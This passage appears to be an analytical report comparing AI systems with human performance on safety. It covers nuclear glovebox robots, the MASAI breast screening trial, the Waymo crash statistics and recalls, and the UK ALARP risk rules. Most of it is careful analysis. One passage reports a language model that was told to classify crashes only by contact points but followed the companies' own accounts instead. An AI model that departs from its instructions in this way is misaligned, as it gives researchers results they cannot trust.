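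The proposals in the 2026 sandbox also show that a site may want AI for reasons other than safety. A weld reader that only just meets its 90% detection target would find no more defects than the industry standard already requires. The quantified benefit is a saving of about £20 million on a typical new plant, which does not itself reduce risk, although the operator could spend some of it on safety. The 2023 sandbox considered a similar argument about an AI that tells inspectors which parts they can skip. Skipping an inspection might be acceptable if the inspectors used the time elsewhere or avoided an unnecessary radiation dose.

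The proposal for sorting nuclear waste has a much harder baseline to beat, because people now inspect the items with the help of gamma-ray checks and put none in the wrong category. The AI detects about 80% of the items it should, and a separate gamma detector then checks those it picks out. The AI would therefore miss about 200 of every 1,000 items it should detect. If the site treats the missed items as the more radioactive type of waste, they use up expensive storage space, but if it treats them as the less radioactive type, dangerous items could end up in the wrong store. The companies want to sort faster while keeping the record of zero errors, so how the site treats missed items by default may matter as much as the AI's accuracy.

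Participants in both sandboxes favoured a gradual start. The 2023 participants suggested that the AI should first give advice and later make decisions under supervision, beginning with systems that don't affect safety. ONR accepts that a new technology may increase uncertainty for a while, provided that the risk stays tolerable and ALARP. It suggests extra safeguards during early operation, some of which the operator could remove once experience shows they are unnecessary. The calculation should also include any exposure that a gradual start prolongs. If the glovebox robot spends its first year practising on harmless material, the ten workers receive another 50 person-mSv.

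### A trial of the whole arrangement

Hospitals can sometimes measure the net effect on risk directly instead of estimating the added and removed risks separately. The Swedish MASAI trial compared standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, with screening supported by AI. The AI scored the risk of each mammogram, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and helped them spot cancers. Because the trial compared whole screening processes, its results would include any harm from radiologists trusting the AI too much and any benefit from the reading time it saved.

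Sánchez describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the researchers reported it only as evidence that detection had not declined. Among all the women, the difference was larger, with the rates of 6.4 and 5.0 already reported.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, about three years after the last woman joined. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They had decided to accept the AI arrangement as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in these cancers.

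| Final result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end is just inside the 20% margin, so the trial shows that the AI arrangement is not much worse on this measure. It doesn't show whether the arrangement is better. Even an 18% increase would mean only about 0.3 more interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.4 more cancers found at screening.

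The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but easy to misread. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the AI group this is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. In total, the AI group had 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 6.76. Because researchers assigned the women at random, both groups should have started with nearly the same number of cancers. The AI group's extra cancers are probably ones that would otherwise have been found in a later screening round, or never. Finding them raises sensitivity without reducing the number of interval cancers.

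*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel reasonably takes this as a sign of real benefit, and later screening rounds could test that interpretation. If the AI helped radiologists find cancers early, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the next round.

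The result applies to the arrangement the researchers tested, and using AI differently can change the balance. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* compares several arrangements. In another Swedish study, one radiologist working with an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women for further tests. In Denmark, AI-assisted reading found one more cancer per 1,000 women and cut recalls by 20.5%. In MASAI's interim analysis, the recall rate was slightly higher with AI (2.2%) than without it (2.0%).

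Britain is now running its own trial, EDITH, with nearly 700,000 women, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer Earlier* describes three groups. One receives standard screening by two experts, and two receive AI-assisted screening in which a second expert reads only the mammograms with a high likelihood of cancer. The researchers will compare costs as well as benefits.

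A nuclear site can't copy this method for its worst accidents, because they are too rare. MASAI's control group had about 93 interval cancers. At 0.13 breaches a year, recording as many breaches would take about 700 years of glovebox operation. The site could use a trial for frequent events, such as jams, false alarms and planted defects, and calculate the risk of rarer ones.

### How medical regulators weigh benefit and risk

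In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices. FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) explains how its reviewers compare benefit and risk. The guidance is not binding and includes worked examples of invented devices. Infection Control Today lists the main factors from an earlier version:

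- the type, size and duration of each benefit and risk
- the probability that a patient will experience the risk
- the alternative treatments available
- how much risk patients will tolerate, and how much they value the treatment

Reviewers need to consider the type of harm as well as the number of people affected. In the MASAI interim analysis, radiologists using AI recalled about two more women per 1,000 screened and found about one more cancer. A recall that finds nothing causes worry and an extra hospital visit, while a missed cancer can be fatal, so most people would probably accept several needless recalls to find one more cancer. The glovebox calculation avoids comparing different types of harm by counting only radiation dose, so it leaves out harms such as contaminated land or an injury to someone freeing the arm.

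Patients' tolerance for risk has no close counterpart at a nuclear site. A woman invited to screening may herself benefit or be harmed, and she can decline. People who live near the site don't benefit when glovebox workers receive less radiation, and they can't opt out of the risk of a breach. The assessor should therefore work out the net risk separately for the workers, the repair team and the neighbours before adding the three together.

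## What the record of driverless cars shows

The glovebox site would need centuries to compare breaches by people with breaches by a robot. Road traffic produces evidence much faster, because cars crash often and police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades. Waymo's driverless taxis now provide the largest direct comparison between an AI system and people doing the same job.

According to Waymo's public data page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that they were in 841 fewer crashes that injured someone than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. It estimates the reduction at 82% for crashes in which an airbag went off and 95% for crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The reduction in injury crashes was also 82% when Waymo published its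 figures at 170 million miles.

### How Waymo built the human benchmark

Waymo's crashes are easier to count than those of human drivers. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. Counting crashes by human drivers takes several steps.

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of traffic in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Because crash rates vary within a county, it weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. If half of its miles are downtown, the downtown crash rate gets half the weight.

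NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the true number is about 1.47 times the number on record (1 ÷ (1 − 0.32)). With this correction, the human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than that. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

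The benchmark counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. A driverless fleet counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so comparing its crash rate with 5.9 million divided by the miles of all drivers would make people look 1.8 times as safe as they are.

Waymo's count of injury crashes includes any crash in which someone was hurt, whoever caused it. It leaves out crashes that a Waymo may have provoked without touching anything, and crashes into a legally parked Waymo. Waymo argues that police records don't count vehicles in those situations either. Its cities get little snow, and it can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour.

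### San Francisco carries much of the result

The table shows injury crashes per million miles in each area. The last column multiplies the difference by Waymo's mileage.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Injury crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 128 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 498 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 109 |
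| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 58 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 49 |

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 59% of the avoided crashes, because its human benchmark is so high. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, estimated a much lower human rate there. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) puts it at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's human benchmark.

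Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.47 in the difference between the two rates, and geography probably explains most of the rest. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo used the county and gave most weight to the streets its taxis use most. Waymo's rate better reflects the driving its cars do, but it depends more on modelling. If IIHS's lower rate replaced Waymo's for San Francisco and everything else stayed the same, the overall reduction would fall from 82% to about 68%, which is still large and a sensible lower figure for an assessor to use.

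### What independent researchers found

Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, after removing duplicates. They did not use Waymo's benchmark or its definition of a crash. For each incident, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They judged that most would not have been reported, and many were scrapes at walking pace.

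Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met the threshold for counting in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers on similar roads in the same areas and years (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's overall rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

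The weak point is the judgement about which crashes people would report. Teoh and colleagues checked it by looking for signs of police involvement, which they found in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. They took this to suggest that their count was, if anything, too high. But applied to Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, those percentages imply that police were involved in about 83 rather than 64, which would make the reduction 59%. Police can attend a crash without filing a report, so 59% is probably too low.

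Insurance claims data do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so better cars explain little of the gap. Waymo worked on the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which makes the study less independent than the IIHS work.

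Another objection is that a driverless taxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect for all operators of automated cars in the federal data. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human drivers' crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless share rises to 44% when empty cars are excluded. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the difference between the human and driverless shares.

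Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Since airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, empty seats can't explain most of the reduction. The reply is convincing for crash rates, but the effect on a whole city also depends on how people would otherwise have travelled. By Waymo's figures, injury crashes would rise only if robotaxis drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. But if their passengers would otherwise have taken a train, almost every robotaxi mile adds some risk.

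### The crashes that remain

The reduction in injury crashes varies by type, so the mix of crashes also changes. Waymo's benchmark predicts 404 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, and its cars had 15. For single-vehicle crashes, the figures are 72 and two. For rear-end crashes, they are 169 and 88. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the injury crashes that remain.

In most rear-end crashes involving a Waymo, the Waymo is the car in front. In the IIHS study's two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, and other drivers rear-ended them 13 times. Jang found the same pattern across the industry. In rear-end crashes serious enough to compare, automated cars hit the vehicle ahead about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, while human-driven cars do both equally often.

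A car that brakes too readily could cause other drivers to hit it from behind. In Denver in August 2026, a driver ran into a stopped car and pushed it into the back of a Waymo. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports that both drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no apparent reason, while the company said it was giving way to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver who had followed too closely. The IIHS figures don't suggest that unexpected braking often causes crashes, because other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit cars driven by people. The uncertainty range for that figure just includes no difference, so the study doesn't rule out that unexpected braking cancels part of the benefit.

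Companies write the descriptions of their own cars' crashes, which can affect any study that relies on them. Jang used a language model to sort the descriptions and told it to judge only by which parts of the cars had touched. The model identified seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, because its answers followed the company's account of events. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the main result. Teoh and colleagues also read company-written descriptions, although three people cross-checked the coding.

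### Too few miles to judge deaths

Americans have a little over one road death for every 100 million miles they drive. A driverless fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would average about three deaths over 271 million miles, and would have none about one time in 20.

The IIHS figures allow a closer comparison because they cover human drivers on similar roads in Waymo's areas. Those drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts twice. At this rate, human drivers would have been involved in six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage.

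Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by June 2026. In San Francisco in January 2025, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind in standing traffic, in a crash involving at least five vehicles. In Arizona that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn, and was thrown into the road. A third fatal crash followed in Dallas in August 2026, when a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body struck the side of an empty Waymo. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

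Two fatal crashes where six would be expected at the human rate looks encouraging, but a fleet with that rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Leaving out crashes that weren't Waymo's fault would make the comparison unfair, because the human figure includes drivers who weren't at fault. With the third crash counted, Waymo would need about 350 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the human one. It drove about 100 million in the first half of 2026, so it could reach that total around the end of the year if no more fatal crashes occur.

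Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to report deaths separately. It cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A simulation by the company that built the software is weak evidence for a death rate. The serious-injury result is much firmer because Waymo had about three such crashes, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from the benchmark.

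Another limit is that the cars travel only on city roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The benchmark covers the same areas, so this doesn't undermine the comparison, but nobody can apply the 82% to a snowy city or a country road.

### Errors that crash figures miss

Since December 2025 Waymo has filed five recalls for behaviour that few attentive drivers would show. In the United States a recall means a company has told NHTSA about a safety defect and must fix it. Waymo owns all its cars and can update their software remotely, so none of them has to go back to a workshop.

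| Recall | Behaviour | Cars | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out | 3,067 | Software update, complete by 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowed for floodwater on a faster road but did not stop | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive, until a final remedy is ready |
| June 2026 | Drove at speed into closed freeway work zones | 3,871 | Software update, complete by 29 June |
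| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept going | 4,488 | In development |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Software update, complete by 6 November |

The school-bus case shows that a change to one part of the software can break another. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. In August 2025 a new release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were in its way, and drove on. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case came on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and began sending out a correction on 5 November. By then police had begun issuing citations. They eventually issued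 12, and nobody was hurt in any of the incidents.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do before it decided on the recall. But a person who passes one usually hasn't noticed the bus or is in a hurry, whereas the Waymo car had detected the bus and stopped before it drove on.

The flood recall follows a similar pattern. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, and slowed down but kept going. In some of the freeway cases, the software gave more weight to avoiding other hazards than to staying out of the work zone. The fault was in how the software responded to what it detected, so tests of whether the cars can recognise water or a school bus would not have found it.

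Errors of this kind also come in clusters. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of driverless cars entering freeway work zones in April and May 2026. Twelve happened on two days, five in Phoenix on one and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on the other. Such clusters are to be expected when every car runs the same software.

The 82% figure leaves out the work-zone entries because none of them caused a collision. It also leaves out the cases in San Francisco where dark traffic lights stranded Waymo's cars, except any that led to a crash. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites a CNN analysis from June 2026 that found hundreds of reports of robotaxis running red lights, driving into oncoming traffic or coming within inches of pedestrians. Waymo called these largely isolated incidents. Without a matching count for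 human drivers, these reports can't show whether robotaxis or people do this more often.

### California closes its freeways to Waymo

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June 2026, as the work-zone update was going out, but its cars later entered closed lanes again. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports 11 entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and the November recall. Three happened on 9 November, three days after Waymo had narrowed its cars' operating conditions to keep them away from closures.

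Two other incidents drew the attention of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

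On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo provides evidence that it has corrected the problem and that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Its service on surface streets continues, and it still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

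The older fix for school buses is also in doubt. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA began to examine in November whether the 2025 update worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. At the end of November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the number of cars under the latest recalls at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

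A defender of Waymo could argue that these incidents matter little compared with the crashes its cars avoid. Even if one closure entry in ten seriously injured a road worker, which is surely too pessimistic, the 24 entries on record for 2026 would have caused two or three serious-injury crashes. Waymo's cars avoided about 55 such crashes on surface streets by June.

Waymo can keep its cars on the streets, where the evidence is good, and off the freeways until the problem with closures is fixed, as the DMV's order requires. The company has published no freeway crash comparison because it has driven too few miles there, so the 82% figure isn't evidence that its freeway service is safe. The freeway risk also falls on road workers, who don't benefit from a passenger's quicker trip. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist, welcomed the restriction and called it "more of a firm hand than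 we've seen before", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

### Other companies' cars

Waymo's record doesn't carry over to other companies. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023. That month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later took action against the company for not reporting the crash fully, and Cruise never resumed the service.

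Cruise published too little about its mileage to calculate a precise crash rate, but the IIHS data allow a rough estimate. Teoh and colleagues found 32 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars in San Francisco, nearly all in 2023. Waymo's rate in the city was 1.56 per million miles. To match it, Cruise would have had to drive more than 20 million miles there, about eight times what Waymo's driverless cars drove in the city in 2023. Cruise's rate was therefore probably much higher. Its crashes also tended to be more serious, since 35% of those it reported to NHTSA would have warranted a police report, compared with 18% of Waymo's. The researchers thought the Cruise car was, or might have been, the main cause of 22% of its driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo, but with so few crashes the difference could be due to chance.

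The companies now entering the market provide even less data to compare with human driving. Amazon's Zoox had ten police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data, all with a person supervising the car. Tesla extended its Austin robotaxi hours in October 2026, but only to 11 p.m. If it published a crash rate, a fair human benchmark would have to exclude the late-night hours, when people crash more often, and the traffic data needed to do that don't exist.

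Jang's method compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, so it doesn't need the missing mileage. Across all operators, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path make up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. With Waymo excluded, driverless cars still struck another vehicle from behind about a seventh as often as they were struck from behind, but the interval for that ratio runs from zero to almost half. The method can show that driverless cars fail differently from people, but not that any one company's cars are safer, because a fleet that crashed ten times as often could have the same mix of crash types.

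Crash counts are also hard to compare over time. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the amount of damage at which a company must report a crash, so later counts leave out many small scrapes that earlier ones include. Growth in mileage has the opposite effect and can raise the totals even if the cars are no less safe. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County went from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but only about five million of the 67 million driverless miles it had driven there by June 2026 date from before 2025. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month, place, type of operation and whether a person was supervising.

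## When the remaining risk is tolerable

A system can be safer than the people it replaces and still be too dangerous to use. California's motor vehicle regulator took Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways even though they injure far fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. Britain's nuclear regulators judge the risk that remains after all the safeguards more systematically, by comparing it with fixed limits that are the same whether a person or a machine does the work.

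### Three regions of risk

HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) introduced the approach, which sorts risks into three regions by a person's annual chance of dying from the activity.

| Region | Worker | Member of the public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The operator has to reduce the risk or stop |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | The operator may go ahead if the risk is ALARP |
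| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Inspectors look for no further improvement |

The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the one for workers, who chose the job and earn a living from it.

These boundaries also appear in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft the regulator consulted on last summer. ONR tolerates an old plant above the upper limit only if the operator can do nothing more in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk soon. A site that wants to install a new AI could hardly use that exception, because it can keep its current arrangement.

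An operator that meets ONR's upper limit must still reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), because that duty is law. The limits have no legal force of their own and serve mainly to direct inspectors' attention. Below the lower boundary, inspectors stop asking for improvements only if the risk estimate is credible, so an operator can't place an AI there by claiming a very small failure rate that no test supports.

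### Gross disproportion

The ALARP duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The usual meaning of that phrase comes from a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board. The operator weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

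No court has said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. ONR decides case by case, but its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) gives a factor of 10 as a starting point for high risks. That factor came from evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, and it means an operator may have to spend up to £10 for £1 worth of safety. Whether a particular company can afford the measure makes no difference.

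An inspector's two basic questions are what more the operator could do and why it shouldn't do that. For familiar hazards, operators usually answer by following established good practice. An AI-controlled robot in a glovebox is clearly a novel case, and in novel cases ONR treats such practice as only a starting point and expects a more detailed argument from first principles.

The assessor's work then runs in roughly this order, and uncertainty about the AI enters at almost every step:

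1. Identify the hazards and everyone they could harm, including repair staff and neighbours. Nobody can list every input that makes the AI fail, so this list will have gaps.
2. Estimate the risk to each group in normal work and in accidents, and compare it with the limits. The site can measure doses in normal work, but the accident estimate depends on how often the AI does something dangerous.
3. Look for ways to remove the hazard, then to reduce it, then to control it with equipment, and only after that rely on procedures and people. A smaller amount of radioactive material in the box protects people however badly the AI behaves. A supervisor protects them only against failures that are visible and slow.
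4. Check what new risks the safeguards create. A force switch that trips for no reason could stop the arm while it holds an open container.
5. Show that each measure the operator has rejected would be grossly disproportionate. That means knowing how much risk the measure would remove, which again depends on how often the AI fails.
6. Repeat the assessment when circumstances change. For an AI component, a new version of the model reopens the second step.

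The licence holder can't pass this work to the AI supplier, because ONR holds the licence holder responsible for nuclear safety and that responsibility can't be delegated. The supplier may know far more about the training data, so the licence holder should secure access to that information before signing the contract.

ONR also expects operators to make up for uncertainty with cautious assumptions, but to check that the caution hasn't accumulated unreasonably. If an assessor triples the estimate at each of four steps to be cautious, the final estimate is 81 times the realistic one.

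### The two people who clear the jams

The glovebox robot spares ten workers 5 mSv each a year, but it jams 12 times a year, and two people each receive 1 mSv every time they free it. The main harm at these doses is a higher chance of dying of cancer, often decades later. The usual estimate of that risk is about 5% per sievert (1,000 mSv), falling in proportion at lower doses, so a worker who receives 5 mSv in a year takes on a risk of 0.005 × 5%, or 2.5 in 10,000.

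| Person | Dose in a year | Added risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Each glovebox worker before the robot | 5 mSv | 2.5 in 10,000 |
| Each of two people who clear all 12 jams | 12 mSv | 6 in 10,000 |
| Each of ten people who take turns | 2.4 mSv | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| A worker at the upper limit | 20 mSv | 10 in 10,000 |

The robot roughly halves the expected deaths from routine work, from one every 400 years to one every 830 years or so. But if two of the original ten workers clear every jam, each of those two workers' risk more than doubles.

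At 6 in 10,000, the pair are still in the tolerable region, so the site wouldn't exceed the upper limit. The ALARP duty might still require it to share the work among more people, since it could easily do so. Sharing the work doesn't lower the total risk, so the operator should first look for ways to prevent jams or free the arm from a distance.

In the paper that accompanied its draft principles, ONR (2026) explains that it uses the average dose of a group of employees to judge collective dose. The average for these ten workers is 2.4 mSv however they divide the jams, so it doesn't reveal that two of them receive 12 mSv each. At 20 jams a year, those two would each receive 20 mSv, which carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 and is the legal dose limit for a worker in a normal year. The combined dose, 40 person-mSv, would still be lower than before the robot was introduced.

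The limit of 1 in 1,000 covers death from any cause at work, not only radiation. Radiation accounts for 6 in 10,000, which leaves the pair 4 in 10,000 for everything else. If the jammed arm sometimes starts moving again while they are working on it, a 1 in 30,000 chance of a fatal blow at each of 12 jams a year would use up that allowance. Nobody could show by testing that the AI's restarts are this rare, but the AI cannot restart the arm if a switch has physically disconnected its power.

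### How often the box may break

On ONR's scale for accidents, the larger the dose, the less likely the accident has to be. The figures below apply to any single accident that could expose someone on the site to radiation.

| Dose to one person | Upper limit | Level at which inspectors stop asking for more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 mSv | Once in 10 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| 20 to 200 mSv | Once in 100 years | Once in 10,000 years |
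| 200 to 2,000 mSv | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| Over 2,000 mSv | Once in 10,000 years | Once in a million years |

The scale leaves out people who go back in afterwards to clean up, so it counts only the dose to whoever is nearby when the box breaks. Suppose that dose is 30 mSv. When the force switch has its own sensor, the box breaks 0.01 times a year, which is the upper limit. When the switch and the AI share a sensor, it breaks 0.11 times a year, 11 times the limit. The robot lowers workers' combined dose until it causes 0.13 extra breaches a year, so a site could reduce that dose by installing the robot and still be far outside ONR's limit.

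Where the hazard is high or the risk is uncertain, ONR's inspectors may concentrate on the hazard. This makes sense for AI, as the glovebox example shows. If the site kept a fifth as much material in the box, a breach would give the nearest person about 6 mSv instead of 30. The accident would move up a row in the table, where the limit is once in ten years. The accident frequency for the robot with its own sensor would then be a tenth of the limit, even with no new evidence about the AI.

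The assessor can also work backwards from the limit. If the AI gets all 2,000 of its risky movements wrong, as the cautious calculation assumes, the switch still lets two through each year. The box has to survive 199 of every 200 such blows to reduce that rate to one in 100 years. Engineers can test this by hitting a spare box with a mechanical arm.

Limits on breaches per year can hide short dangerous periods. If a faulty update makes unsafe movements ten times as frequent for one month before anyone notices, the average breach rate over ten years rises by only 7.5%, but the box is ten times as likely to break during that month. ONR expects operators to assess periods of heightened risk separately, and doesn't accept a longer-term average or the shortness of the period as the whole justification. An operator who knows that updates can go wrong should therefore plan for such periods, for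 example by running each new version on harmless material first.

### What a better gripper is worth

Suppose a redesigned gripper would halve jams to six a year. It would avoid 12 person-mSv of radiation dose a year, or 0.0006 expected deaths. If the site values preventing a death at £2 million, this is worth £1,200 a year, or £12,000 over the robot's ten-year life, which is less than the gripper's £30,000 cost.

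The gripper costs 2.5 times its benefit. That is not grossly disproportionate under a factor of 10, or even a factor of 3, so the operator has to buy it. If the law required only measures whose benefits exceed their costs, the operator could refuse.

The gripper is an easy case because the site can count jams, but a second force switch is harder. Suppose it would cost £50,000 and stop nine in ten of the remaining breaches. With ten unsafe movements a year, it would prevent 0.009 breaches, or 1.8 person-mSv, a year. That is worth £1,800 over ten years, or £18,000 even multiplied by ten, so the operator could reject the switch because its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

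That refusal depends on the figure of ten unsafe movements a year. If the AI makes 20, the box breaks once in 50 years, which is twice the upper limit on how often a 30 mSv dose may occur, and the operator has to act even though the cost calculation still favours refusing. A site exactly at the limit has no room for error in its estimate of the AI's unsafe movements, so it should either buy the switch or reduce the amount of material in the box.

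These calculations include only deaths from radiation and leave out the cost of a contaminated building. ONR accepts cost-benefit calculations as support for an ALARP argument, but treats the ALARP test as mainly a matter of reasoned judgement.

### The dispute over the British standard

Both the lower boundary and the gross disproportion test are under review. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent group led by the economist John Fingleton, reported to the government in November 2025. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* calls for the government to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector instead of leaving it to individual regulators.

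*The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), an analysis by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, explains the two proposals. Under the first, risks at or below the broadly acceptable level would count as ALARP unless there were strong and compelling reasons to the contrary. Under the second, a proportionality test would replace the gross disproportion test. The operator would consider the nature of the hazard, the likelihood and scale of the harm, the cost and difficulty of the measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

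The second proposal has some legal support. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes a 2011 judgment in Britain's highest court that called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". The Act refers only to what is reasonably practicable.

In March 2026 the UK government promised to carry out all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations. Its *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) differs slightly from the Taskforce in promising to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, which need not mean abolishing it. The government planned to consult by the summer and finish by the end of the year. In May, DESNZ's *NGO Forum* (2026), the minutes of a meeting between the energy department and campaign groups, recorded officials as saying that "proportionality" had no current definition. They were still working out how a change would affect other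 industries, because the Act applies to all of them.

The government's main complaint concerns very small doses. Under ONR's existing guidance, inspectors need not press for lower public doses below 0.02 mSv a year. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources, so 0.02 mSv is less than three days' worth. The government considers the 0.02 mSv threshold overly conservative and blames it for costly upgrades with no health benefit.

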